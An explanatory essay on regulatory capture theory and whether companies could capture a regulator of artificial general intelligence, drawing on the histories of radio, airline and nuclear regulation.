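# Regulatory Capture and Artificial General Intelligence

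## What is regulatory capture, and what would prove it?

Regulatory capture is a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Scholars developed the idea in the twentieth century, largely by studying American railways, airlines, trucking and broadcasting. In these industries, agencies that Congress had created to restrain companies often seemed to work on the companies' behalf.

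Accusations of regulatory capture are now common in AI politics. Some critics accuse the largest AI companies of seeking rules that would shut out smaller rivals. Others accuse the same companies of weakening the rules. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) questions the sincerity of some of these accusations, since companies also make them when doing so seems to serve their own interests. The stakes are highest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some doubt that companies could capture an AGI regulator in the familiar way, because the technology is so new and its makers do not fully understand it. Whether they are right depends on what capture consists of and what evidence would establish it.

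### Why a small industry can beat a large public

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, and that officials design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit rather than to protect the public. He treated regulation as a product with buyers and sellers. Only the state can lawfully force people to pay or obey, and companies can offer votes and money for the use of that power. They may want cash subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or fixed prices.

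Stigler thought most industries would rather control entry than receive cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. Quotas on imported oil cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have gained as much from $2.5 billion in cash, but refiners still had reason to prefer quotas, since they would have had to split the cash with every new refinery. Economists call a cost or rule that burdens newcomers more than established firms an entry barrier, and they call the established firms incumbents. Stigler's most direct example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

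Stigler explained why voters tolerate regulatory capture by drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, who had studied why some groups organise and others do not (ProMarket, 2021). Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million people $5 a year and passes the money to five companies, which gain $100 million each. Each company can sensibly spend several million on lawyers, lobbyists and donations, but a citizen who gives up an evening to read the draft rule loses more than the $5 at stake. Anyone who organises a protest also does the work for people who stay at home, because everybody gets the lower price whether or not they helped to win it. Five companies can solve that problem in one meeting. Elections do little to correct the imbalance, since each voter chooses one representative for many issues. A politician who refuses favours to industries makes determined enemies of them and usually gains very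 few grateful supporters.

The mechanism has held up better than the general law Stigler drew from it. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the United States deregulated airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas within about a decade of his article, and that Congress passed consumer and environmental laws that industry had fought. Sam Peltzman adjusted the theory in 1976, arguing that officials seek as much political support as they can get from all sides, so no single group gets everything it wants. Stigler himself saw that organised opponents make a difference. Businesses had reason to resist licensing laws, and the occupations that won them worked for businesses less often than those that did not. The remaining claim is that a few producers with a great deal at stake will usually put more effort into shaping a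 rule than a dispersed public will, and the most advanced AI has few producers and a very large public.

### Keeping rivals out, or keeping rules away

Stigler described companies that want more regulation, provided it falls on somebody else. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) adds a second form, in which companies want less regulation and use their influence to remove, dilute or delay rules. The book calls this corrosive capture, though weakening capture is a plainer name. Companies can achieve it through softer wording, infrequent enforcement or pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state laws. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the national banks and federal thrifts they supervised.

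*Conclusion*, Moss and Carpenter's closing chapter in the same book, judges that weakening rules is probably now considerably more common than building entry barriers. One reason is that companies find it easier to unite behind lower costs, which help them all, than behind a barrier that helps some and hurts others. The legal scholar and judge Richard Posner concluded from the same change that the word "capture" is no longer useful, because companies that merely want to be rid of a rule have not captured anything. Moss and Carpenter kept the word and widened its meaning. Their choice suits the AI debate, in which companies are accused of both kinds of capture and each kind calls for a different remedy. Repealing a licensing rule would remove an entry barrier, but repealing a safety rule that companies have already weakened would remove whatever protection was left.

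Repeal is a drastic response to most capture. In the simplest version of Moss and Carpenter's account, the public should keep a rule as long as its benefits exceed its costs plus the loss from industry influence. A rule with benefits of 100 and costs of 40 is worth 60. If industry influence reduces that by 30, the public still gains 30 and would do better to repair the rule than to abolish it. If influence reduces it by 70, the public loses 10 and would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one. Moss and Carpenter call only this last case strong capture, and they suspect that it is quite rare.

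### How influence reaches an official

Much of the modern literature on American regulation concerns information, and little of it concerns bribery. Information asymmetry means that a company knows relevant facts the regulator does not, such as how often its product failed in private tests. The regulator has to ask for these facts, and the company can choose what to show. Wei and colleagues distinguish between companies that withhold or select information and companies that send an agency so many similar submissions that its staff cannot weigh them. But relying on a company's knowledge does not by itself mean that officials are captured. Moss and Carpenter cite work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, who showed that in complex fields a regulator acting for the public may still have to defer to industry to learn anything at all, which can look the same as capture from outside.

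A second channel is the revolving door, the movement of staff between government and the industry it regulates. An official who hopes for a job at a company may go easy on it. Between 2009 and the middle of 2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak (2014) argued that this movement also inclined regulators and bankers' representatives to trust each other, because they were the same people at different points in their careers.

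Kwak used the term cultural capture for influence that works through shared background, personal ties or admiration, without payment or pressure. He traced it to people's tendencies to favour those they see as members of their own group, defer to those of higher status, and listen to those they know socially. Laboratory experiments support the first two. Participants whom researchers sorted into arbitrary groups gave more money to members of their own group. In a bargaining game, players received better offers if the experimenters had labelled them "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were in effect random. Dividing small sums in a laboratory is very different from writing a banking rule, and Kwak conceded that in most real cases it will be impossible to prove that culture decided the outcome. He illustrated the idea with a visit to a large bank in 2010 by staff preparing the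 new federal consumer protection bureau for finance. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors, but who worked for the bank's existing federal regulator. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you."

Researchers are still trying to make the idea measurable. *Cultural capture among regulators* (2025), a systematic review of 39 works, defines cultural capture as social and psychological processes that align regulators' beliefs and behaviour with those of the companies they regulate and sideline other views. The review proposes 33 behavioural signs that investigators could look for. These signs seem likely to appear among regulators of advanced AI, because many people with the necessary technical knowledge have worked for AI companies, studied with their staff or hope to join them.

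Industry influence can also work alongside moral campaigning. The economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) takes its title from American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws out of moral conviction, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut down legal competitors for the day. Yandle argued that a rule is most successful when it has both kinds of supporter, since the campaigners supply a public justification and the profit-seekers supply resources.

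The two groups want slightly different things, and the difference shows in the details of the rules they support. Yandle observed in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that a bootlegger wants to stop legal sales on Sunday but doesn't want people to stop drinking. His best modern example was the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required all new coal-fired power plants to install expensive scrubbers to clean their smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. So did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, because the requirement took away much of the advantage of cleaner western coal. A limit on emissions that let each plant choose its own method would have served the environmentalists' purpose without helping the eastern mines.

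Yandle's theory is easy to misuse. A rule can be good, and the people campaigning for it sincere, even if a company stands to profit from it. Nor does the campaigners' sincerity guarantee that the rule is good. An investigator can use the pairing of campaigners and companies to decide which clauses to read closely.

### A test in two parts

Wei and colleagues' definition separates these questions. Capture requires that a policy outcome goes against the public interest and that industry influence on policymakers caused it. Four invented cases show how the two conditions combine. In each, a government agency is deciding which AI system failures companies must report.

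- *Influence with a good result.* A company's engineers show the agency that its draft overlooks a dangerous kind of failure. The agency adds it, and the public gains. The company has influenced the rule, perhaps for the sake of its own reputation, but nobody has captured anything.
- *A bad result without influence.* No company contacts the agency. Its overworked staff borrow a definition from another industry, the definition fits software badly, and serious failures go unreported. The companies save money and are delighted. This is a policy failure, and their delight does not turn it into capture.
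- *Both.* The agency has a sound draft. Companies lobby against it and threaten to move jobs elsewhere, and the agency gives way by narrowing the definition until serious failures drop out of it. This is capture.
- *Neither.* Staff write a sound definition on their own and keep to it under no pressure from anyone.

The narrowed definition is an easy case because, in the story, the agency had a sound draft before the lobbying began. Suppose instead that the staff had already decided to narrow the definition because they had too few people to read the reports. The record would contain the same lobbying and the same bad rule, but the lobbying would not have caused the rule. An investigator has to work out what the agency would have done if the companies had stayed silent, and can seldom establish that directly from documents.

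Carpenter and Moss set a stricter standard. They say anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that others could refute, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted intentionally and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. They also describe capture as industry bending regulation "consistently or repeatedly", whereas Wei and colleagues would count a single outcome. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases and consider false alarms a bigger problem. But it will miss more than they acknowledge where lobbying happens in private, as Wei and colleagues say most of it does, so a failure to prove capture there is weak evidence that none took place.

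Older scholarship often fell well short of this standard. Writers have long quoted an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that such a commission would take the railways' view more and more as it got older. Carpenter and Moss reply that the letter records a prediction by an interested observer and contains no evidence of what the commission later did.

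Stigler's own statistics have a similar weakness. He found that in the early 1930s American states allowed heavier trucks where railways carried freight over longer distances. He argued that trucks competed with railways mainly on short routes, so railways with short routes pressed harder for limits. Carrigan and Coglianese, following Carpenter, note that states with long rail routes may simply be thinly populated. Heavy trucks endanger fewer people in such states, so a regulator who cared only about safety would have produced the same pattern. Stigler had better evidence in the wording of two state laws. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a load of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and to 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Road safety gives no obvious reason to count railway stations, but railways had a very good reason to want such a rule if they were trying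 to limit competition from trucks.

### Whose public interest?

Evidence about lobbying bears on the second part of the test. It can be harder to prove the first part, that the outcome harmed the public, even when every document is available. Kwak gives an example from banking. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. While the case was under way, the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which meant only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank based its card business, would apply. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won. Twenty-five states had supported Smiley, but fifteen had supported the bank.

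A critic would say the regulator had protected a company from its own customers. A defender could answer that banks can lend more cheaply to everyone when they no longer have to follow fifty different sets of fee rules. Kwak, who is himself critical of financial deregulation, concluded that nobody could call deregulation as a whole contrary to the public interest as people understood it at the time. He did not think even the crisis that began in 2007 settled the question, because a reasonable policy can have an unlucky result.

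One way to judge capture is to ask whether the agency did what the legislature told it to do. This works well in some cases. Kwak thought the Federal Reserve's decision not to examine nonbank mortgage lenders was hard to defend, because a 1994 statute covered certain mortgages regardless of who issued them. The test fails if companies also shaped the statute, and it cannot be applied where no statute exists. Economists might prefer to add up costs and benefits. Carpenter and Moss do not choose between these approaches and ask only that accusers state which account of the public interest they are using. An article in ProMarket suggests an agreed index of capture but acknowledges that the field still lacks both the measures and enough unbiased people to apply them.

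People disagree about what AI regulation should achieve. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 named 14 different goals, among them safety, innovation and competition, and some of these conflict. If the largest companies lobbied for a law requiring a licence to train very powerful models, a person who thinks such a model could cause a catastrophe would see a good rule that some companies support out of self-interest. A person who thinks the danger is remote would see incumbents locking out their rivals. The two may agree on every fact about who met whom and who paid for what, but disagree about how dangerous the models will be. With AGI, that forecast concerns systems that do not yet exist or that people have only begun to study. Accusations of capture in this field therefore often depend on an unstated estimate of risk, which a reader needs to know to judge them fairly.

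### Who regulates advanced AI now

Definitions of AGI vary, and lawmakers have mostly based their rules on something easier to measure. The term "frontier developer" ordinarily means a company that trains the most capable AI models of the day, but New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act defines it more precisely. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act covers anyone who has trained a broad, adaptable model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California uses the same figures. The 10²⁶ figure is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model falls under a rule. An AGI trained with less computation would escape the definition, however capable it was.

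As of December 2026, the bodies that make or enforce rules for these companies vary, and several are very new. In the United States, Congress has passed no general law on frontier models. The Commerce Department controls exports and tests models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Federal Trade Commission applies older law against unfair and deceptive practices. In California, where the frontier AI law SB 53 has been in force since January, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents and the Attorney General can sue. New York has created an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) inside its financial regulator. DIGIT will oversee large developers when the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. DIGIT made its first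 full-time hire only in September, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, and the state's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A similar law in Illinois, which adds independent audits, also takes effect at the start of 2027. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and can request information from their makers, while national authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act. Britain relies on existing regulators, such as Ofcom for online safety and the Competition and Markets Authority for competition. Its AI Security Institute, a research body, tests frontier models and advises the government but cannot fine a company or block a release.

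## Why might a regulator of AGI be hard to capture?

Most accounts of capture describe an established agency and an industry that has dealt with it for years. In these accounts, the rules stay the same long enough for companies to see what they stand to gain, and the companies broadly agree on what they want. Regulation of AGI has hardly any of these features. According to the argument from novelty, an AGI regulator will therefore be hard for companies to capture, at least for now.

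### Capture as a sign of age

The argument draws on *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), in which the political scientist Marver Bernstein examined the American commissions that regulate particular industries at some distance from ordinary politics. He concluded that these commissions pass through four phases, which Zellner summarises in *The Behavior of Regulatory Commissions* (1974).

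During gestation, organised groups press for a law against some abuse, and the legislature passes one that leaves the new agency's duties vague. In youth, the commissioners have the public's attention and "an aggressive, crusading spirit". They open cases on their own initiative and try new methods. In maturity, the public forgets why it wanted the agency, work becomes routine, and the commissioners struggle to keep their budget unless the industry speaks up for them. In old age, the agency guards existing arrangements while its backlog grows and its funds shrink. This can last a long time, until a newly discovered abuse leads to a new law and the cycle begins again.

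Later scholars offered reasons why agencies might become easier to capture over time. Richard Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, suggested that legislators are strongly interested in a problem when they create an agency to deal with it, but then turn to other problems and no longer have time to supervise the agency. David Martimort (1999), in *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies*, modeled capture mathematically as the result of repeated dealings between an interest group and an agency. Repeated dealings help sustain a tacit bargain, which neither side can enforce in court. Suppose an official could save a company $50 million by interpreting a rule leniently, and hopes for a well-paid job there in three years. The official has to trust the company, and the best reason to trust it is that earlier lenient officials got such jobs. New York's DIGIT office is too new to have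 former officials whom a company could have rewarded.

### The case for AGI as an exception

Many places have no AGI regulator for a company to capture. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) describe a US government that relies on laws written for other purposes and industries, and they urge Congress to create an expert agency. In Britain, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), some people want the AI Security Institute to become the regulator, while others fear that this would damage its cooperation with companies on safety research.

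Rules about frontier AI also go out of date quickly. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) estimates that AI algorithms become roughly 400 per cent more efficient each year. If that means a developer can reach the same performance with a fifth of the computation, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 2 × 10²⁵ next year and 4 × 10²⁴ the year after. An equally capable model would then fall well below the compute threshold in the New York and California laws. Computation is also getting cheaper, so a threshold that only the largest companies reach today may soon cover much smaller ones. A company that lobbied over the threshold could not be sure whether it would keep competitors out or let them escape regulation. A company would spend far less on a rule that might protect it for two years than on one that lasted as long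 as the Civil Aeronautics Board's exclusion of new trunk airlines, which continued for about forty.

Even a lasting rule helps a company only if the company has guessed correctly where the technology is going. In 2023, after AI leaders had asked the US Senate for regulation, former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote on his blog Hardcore Software that early leaders are almost always wrong about the speed and direction of innovation. His favourite example was the 1982 settlement in which AT&T gave up its local telephone companies and kept its long-distance service. AT&T expected long-distance landlines to be the valuable part, treated mobile phones as an afterthought, and lost the wireless market. A frontier developer that wrote its own licensing rule today might likewise protect a method of building AI that everyone later abandons.

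AI companies also disagree publicly about what the rules should be. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column hostile to Anthropic and OpenAI, argues that a federal approval process would suit those two companies and hurt Meta, which offers open models. Ball expects teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies to lobby a central AI regulator too, since AI threatens their business. According to Zellner, Stigler thought that an agency with such varied responsibilities would be harder to capture than one that mainly regulated a single industry.

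Public attention may also make a regulator of AGI harder to capture. The commissions Bernstein described became more lenient after the public lost interest, and the public is still very interested in AI. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing the industry of "gambling with our lives", his post drew 165 million views. Townhall reports that within days Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a cabinet-level AI agency.

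Barry Weingast (1978), in *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, gave a theoretical reason to expect voters' attention to protect an agency from capture. In his model, legislators gain by making an agency serve the public as long as voters choose between candidates partly on that issue. Once voters stop doing so, only the industry still offers political rewards, and policy shifts in its favor. Policy can shift back if voters return to the issue. Weingast compared the model with two rivals, Bernstein's life cycle and the theory that industries design their own agencies, using the budgets of agencies in five fields. His model best explained four, including workplace safety and nuclear power, but none of the three could explain the Food and Drug Administration. He called the results tentative, but they suggest that AI companies will struggle to capture a regulator while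 voters stay engaged.

### Do the companies want protection?

AI companies may also have little motive to seek rules that protect them from competitors. Such rules came up in only three of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues held with policy experts in January and February 2024, and two of those three experts doubted that they mattered. One, an executive at an American think tank, said that AI companies were not trying to build barriers through regulation because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully. The other, a think-tank economist, said that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training ...". For example, a $5 million licence would add only 0.5% to the cost of a newcomer's $1 billion training run.

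Ball says the technology industry as a whole has been "remarkably unlikely" in recent decades to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. On this view, AI companies share the industry's habit of avoiding regulators, unlike the airlines and truckers in Stigler's examples.

The last claim is that company leaders share the public's interest in preventing a catastrophe. Bernstein's *The Regulatory Process* (1961) observed that agencies responsible for health and safety often come to see the public interest much as the companies do. "No firm wants to construct an unsafe nuclear reactor," he wrote. With AGI the shared interest may be stronger, because the people running the companies would be among the victims. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the probability that AI kills humanity within ten years at more than ten per cent, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic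 Is Actually About*. Someone who believes that has a strong personal reason to want an effective regulator.

### How the premises fare in 2026

The link between age and capture is weaker than Bernstein's four phases suggest. By 1961 Bernstein himself was complaining that the general claim of industry capture had gained credence "partly by repetition", and that scholars had published few detailed studies. Zellner later tested several theories against about seventy years of budgets at Virginia's State Corporation Commission, and the life-cycle theory was not one of the two that fitted best. Weingast's findings also suggest a role for public attention, which often fades with time but doesn't have to.

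A new AI agency might need industry's support from the start, a weakness Bernstein associated with mature agencies, if Congress underfunds it. Ball notes that Congress has left the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips short of money and dependent on outdated computer systems, although the controls have often had support from both parties.

Officials and companies can also get to know each other before an agency opens. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees predicted that industry would eagerly recruit whoever wrote the first AI rules. Another compared the field to nuclear power in the 1950s, because few credible experts were both independent of industry and unlikely to join it later. De Chiara and Schwarz's *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* shows how such hiring can influence officials without any explicit deal. A job, unlike a bribe, is a public reward,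 so officials still in government can see how a company treats those it regards as friendly, and an industry norm of rewarding friendly officials can form. The first employees of an AI agency could infer such a norm from the careers of former congressional staff.

Rapid technological change lowers the value of a rule fixed in a statute, but it also makes an agency more reliant on companies to keep its rules current. Bernstein thought that regulating an industry can become indistinguishable from promoting it when the technology is unstable and relatively untested. Staff who licensed reactors had to consult the companies closely because reactor technology was still unsettled. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) also lists rapid innovation among the conditions that make capture more likely, along with the companies' superior information and concentrated resources.

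Governments can avoid having to keep updating compute thresholds by writing rules for companies instead of models, as Ball recommends. New York's law already bases its heavier duties partly on revenue. But companies last much longer than models, so rules written for them may last long enough to be worth influencing. Ball calls the risk of capture under such rules "a crucial topic".

Companies also need less foresight than the AT&T example implies. Whatever form AI takes in five years, an audit costing $2 million a year will burden a company with billions in revenue less than one with $10 million. Frontier developers do ask for particular rules. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to require transparency and outside audits. The same month OpenAI published an essay by its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, that called for mandatory national safety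 regulation and endorsed four California bills. The companies may want these rules because they think the dangers are real, but the requests show that they can tell which rules they prefer. Sinofsky expected early leaders to ask for rules anyway, and thought overconfidence was the most likely reason. If they guess wrong, the public may be left with a bad rule that does not even benefit the company that asked for it.

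The companies' public disagreements offer limited protection. Amodei had also proposed that the leading companies slow down together and give outside evaluators desks in their offices, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement within a day, according to Townhall. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, warned that a framework created by the companies would be "another bid for regulatory capture". Posner had noticed that theories of capture could not predict which side an agency would take when the companies it regulated wanted different things, but this flaw in the theories does not stop one side from winning. Ball is not reassured by the many other lobbies either, because he fears that each would use a central regulator to hold back products that compete with its own members, for example by requiring a licensed professional to review an AI system's work.

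Public attention is probably the best support for the argument that a regulator of AGI would be hard to capture, but it is hard to measure and may not last. Townhall cites a sample of 3,500 accounts that reposted Coxon's message, of which 76 per cent were foreign, whereas Weingast's model depends on people who vote. Weingast also expected mass movements for regulation to fade. Even engaged voters are more likely to notice whether Congress passes an AI law than how the law defines a reportable incident.

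Of the two experts' remarks from 2024, the point about commercialisation no longer holds, because frontier developers now sell their products on a very large scale. These sales have not made them profitable, and Townhall expects OpenAI to lose about $14 billion in 2026. The column argues that a barrier against competitors is the cheapest advantage available to companies in this position. The cost of training still deters most people who want to build a leading model from scratch, but it gives less protection against a rival whose model is slightly worse and free to download. Townhall puts Meta's open models only about four months behind the best closed ones. A licensing rule could affect such rivals greatly even if it added little to the cost of a billion-dollar training run.

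Ball's claim covers only one kind of lobbying. He adds in a note that large technology companies have often turned existing rules to their advantage instead of seeking new barriers, citing Amazon's treatment of antitrust law. An industry with that record might still work hard to weaken new rules. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared this, and industry hired 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023.

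People who all fear catastrophe can still disagree about how much risk to accept. Suppose a company's leaders believe that another month of testing would reduce the chance of disaster by one in ten thousand but would let a rival take the lead. Everyone on Earth would benefit from the testing, but only the company would be worse off competitively. Its leaders might release the model at once and sincerely believe that the rival would have been more reckless. They could also support strict rules for everybody, so that being cautious would no longer put them behind. Amodei's proposal for a joint slowdown fits that reasoning. Fear of catastrophe therefore gives company leaders a reason to want some effective regulation, though not necessarily the amount the public would choose.

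### Designing a regulator from the start

Even if every premise held, the argument would show only that no company has yet captured an AGI agency through years of dealing with it. Companies might still be able to shape a new one. Posner raised this objection to life-cycle theories in 1974, writing that their supporters never explained why an industry could take over an existing agency but not obtain the creation of a friendly one. He pointed out that railways, truckers, airlines and AT&T had all supported laws to regulate their own industries. Carney (2026) makes the same objection in the current dispute in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, arguing that big business doesn't need to capture regulations it created.

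Novelty offers little protection against capture. Tacit bargains with officials depend on trust, which takes time to build, but a favour written into a statute does not, because officials and courts have to apply the law. The vague mandate that Bernstein described in the gestation phase also gives companies an opening. In his account, the groups pressing for a law were mostly trying to restrain an industry, whereas those now pressing for AI laws include the largest AI companies.

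A proposal by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, illustrates the problem. On 14 July 2026 he called for a standards body that would examine frontier models up to thirty days before release. Models might later have to pass its tests to be sold in the United States. Tech Trenches' *The AI Regulator Funded by the Labs It Inspects* objects that most of the money would come from industry and that the companies would help to develop the first tests. As safeguards, Hassabis proposed a board of independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, with no company executives, and said the body would eventually write its own tests, though he did not say when. He modeled the body on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, which received $958.8 million in regulatory fees from its member firms in 2024.

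Hassabis's proposal is not yet an example of capture, since it has produced no policy and might serve the public well. But a body set up this way would depend on the industry's money and knowledge from the start, rather than becoming dependent over time.

Companies can also benefit when a government creates no regulator at all. Posner asked why an industry strong enough to capture an agency would not prevent the legislature from creating it. He meant this as a criticism of capture theory, but AI companies do have that option. A company that wants no rules does not need to predict which rule would favour it, and it can argue that lawmakers should wait because the technology is new.

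## Did regulators of earlier new technologies escape capture?

If novelty protects regulators from capture, agencies created for young industries should have resisted it in their early years. American radio, airlines and nuclear power had such agencies, while cryptocurrency developed largely without one at the national level. These four cases are famous partly because critics have alleged capture in them, so they cannot show how often companies capture young regulators. One clear example among them would still refute the claim that capture does not happen early. Britain's regulation of fertility treatment, which has a much better reputation, helps balance the selection.

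### Radio

Regular broadcasting began in the United States in November 1920, when a station in Pittsburgh announced the results of the presidential election. By the end of 1922 there were 576 stations, according to *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (Hazlett, 1990). Herbert Hoover, the commerce secretary, licensed them under a 1912 law written for radio telegraphy. When the frequencies filled up, he stopped issuing licences, and newcomers had to buy an existing station to get its frequency. In 1926 RCA paid AT&T $1 million for the New York station WEAF, of which $200,000 was for the equipment and $800,000 for the frequency.

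In April 1926 a federal court ruled that Hoover had no authority to ration frequencies. Stations then changed frequencies as they pleased, and about 75 new ones had gone on air by December. Congress responded in February 1927, when broadcasting was a little over six years old, by passing the Radio Act. The act created a Federal Radio Commission and required it to grant licences according to "public interest, convenience, or necessity".

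Hazlett argues that the act was a bargain, though many accounts treat it as a cure for interference. The major broadcasters asked for licensing in the public interest in November 1925, before interference was a serious problem. They worried that the courts would force Hoover to license every applicant. At an industry conference, their new trade association said that any law should give "due consideration" to existing stations, and the conference voted against increasing the number of broadcast frequencies by about half.

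Hazlett also points out that a court had found a simpler solution. In November 1926 a Chicago judge held that the *Chicago Tribune*'s station had acquired a right to its frequency by using it first, and ordered a rival to stay at least 50 kilocycles away. Within weeks Congress passed a resolution requiring broadcasters to give up any such claim. In Hazlett's view, broadcasters accepted government supervision in exchange for protection from newcomers, while politicians gained influence over radio.

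The new commission's early decisions suited the large stations. It organised itself on 15 March 1927 and refused to widen the broadcast band on 5 April. It sent established stations back to their old frequencies, and the number of educational stations fell from 98 in 1927 to 43 in 1933. The commission had little capacity to resist pressure. In its first annual report, the Federal Radio Commission (1927) said a lack of funds had handicapped it while it worked out new frequencies, power levels and hours for 732 stations. It also lost two members within a year, according to *The Davis Amendment and The Federal Radio Act of 1927*.

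Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, read the same debates and concluded that lawmakers mainly feared a few owners controlling what the country heard. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas told the House in 1926 that if a trust bought every newspaper, somebody could start another, but that the public could not do the same with radio because the number of stations was limited. The act also barred foreigners from holding licences, which incumbents had no financial reason to want because it reduced the number of possible buyers for their stations. Moss and Fein accept that the commission favoured commercial broadcasters and that the networks did very well, but they think it is too great a leap to infer that Congress and the broadcasters had colluded from the start.

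Historians also disagree about the decision on the broadcast band. According to *Regulatory Case Studies* (2014), David Moss and Jonathan Decker found that every relevant interest group, from set manufacturers to listeners, supported the commission, and that the incumbent broadcasters were among the least united. ProMarket explains that manufacturers feared stations on new wavelengths would make their receivers obsolete. Support may not have been quite so complete, since Hazlett mentions a listeners' association in Indiana that wanted engineers to study a wider band. He also argued that listeners would have lost nothing from a wider band, because anyone happy with the existing stations could have kept their old set. His sequel, *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum in the 1934 Communications Act* (2014), adds that Congress re-enacted the whole scheme after watching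 it operate for seven years, which he treats as evidence of what lawmakers had wanted.

The evidence on radio does not establish capture by the two-part test, because the harm to the public and the broadcasters' role in causing it are both in dispute. But it still weakens the argument from novelty, because the largest companies received much of what they had asked for from a commission that was a few weeks old. They had not needed years of dealing with the commission, because Hoover had been inviting them to annual conferences on radio policy since 1922. Hazlett wrote in 1990 that broadcasters still worked under essentially the system of 1927, despite enormous changes in the technology.

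### Airlines and nuclear power

Radio grew quickly without much government help, but airlines and nuclear power did not. Congress told the regulators of those two industries to build them up as well as regulate them.

*How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) traces government intervention in commercial aviation to the industry's beginnings after the First World War. The United States had 16 trunk airlines by 1938, when Congress passed the Civil Aeronautics Act. The reasoning at the time, according to FindLaw (1998), was that a new industry needed protection and subsidy to develop while railways still dominated passenger travel. The airlines also lobbied for the law because they had been underbidding one another for airmail contracts. The Civil Aeronautics Board let the 16 airlines keep their routes. Over the next four decades, it rejected nearly a hundred requests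 from companies that wanted to enter the business.

The airlines plainly gained from this, though less than one might expect. Because the board also controlled fares, the airlines competed by scheduling more flights, and the cost of flying half-empty aircraft used up much of the extra revenue. Scholars still disagree about whether to call the arrangement capture. The board was following a statute that told it to promote air transport, and in 1938 there was a respectable case for doing so. By the 1960s the airlines were no longer a fragile new industry, but they still had the protection Congress had designed for one.

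In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings after the Civil Aeronautics Board moved to end cheap charter fares across the Atlantic. The board then set up a committee to review its own rules, and the committee recommended deregulation, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*. Congress opened the market in 1978 and later closed the board. Passengers had waited forty years for this, but it shows that an agency can change course even after serving an industry for decades.

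The US government was keener on nuclear power than the companies were. Until 1954, American law did not allow private firms to own reactors. The Atomic Energy Act of that year opened the field and made one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, responsible for both promoting nuclear power and policing its safety. The country had no full-scale commercial nuclear plant at the time. Electricity companies and reactor manufacturers made it clear that they would not build without some limit on their liability, so in 1957 Congress capped it at $560 million for a single accident.

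The two duties soon conflicted. In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, between Detroit and Toledo. The commission's own safety advisers reported that they had too little information to be confident it could operate safely there. The commission granted a construction permit anyway, and in 1966 part of the reactor's fuel melted, although no significant radiation escaped. Congress split the commission in 1974, giving safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and promotion to another body.

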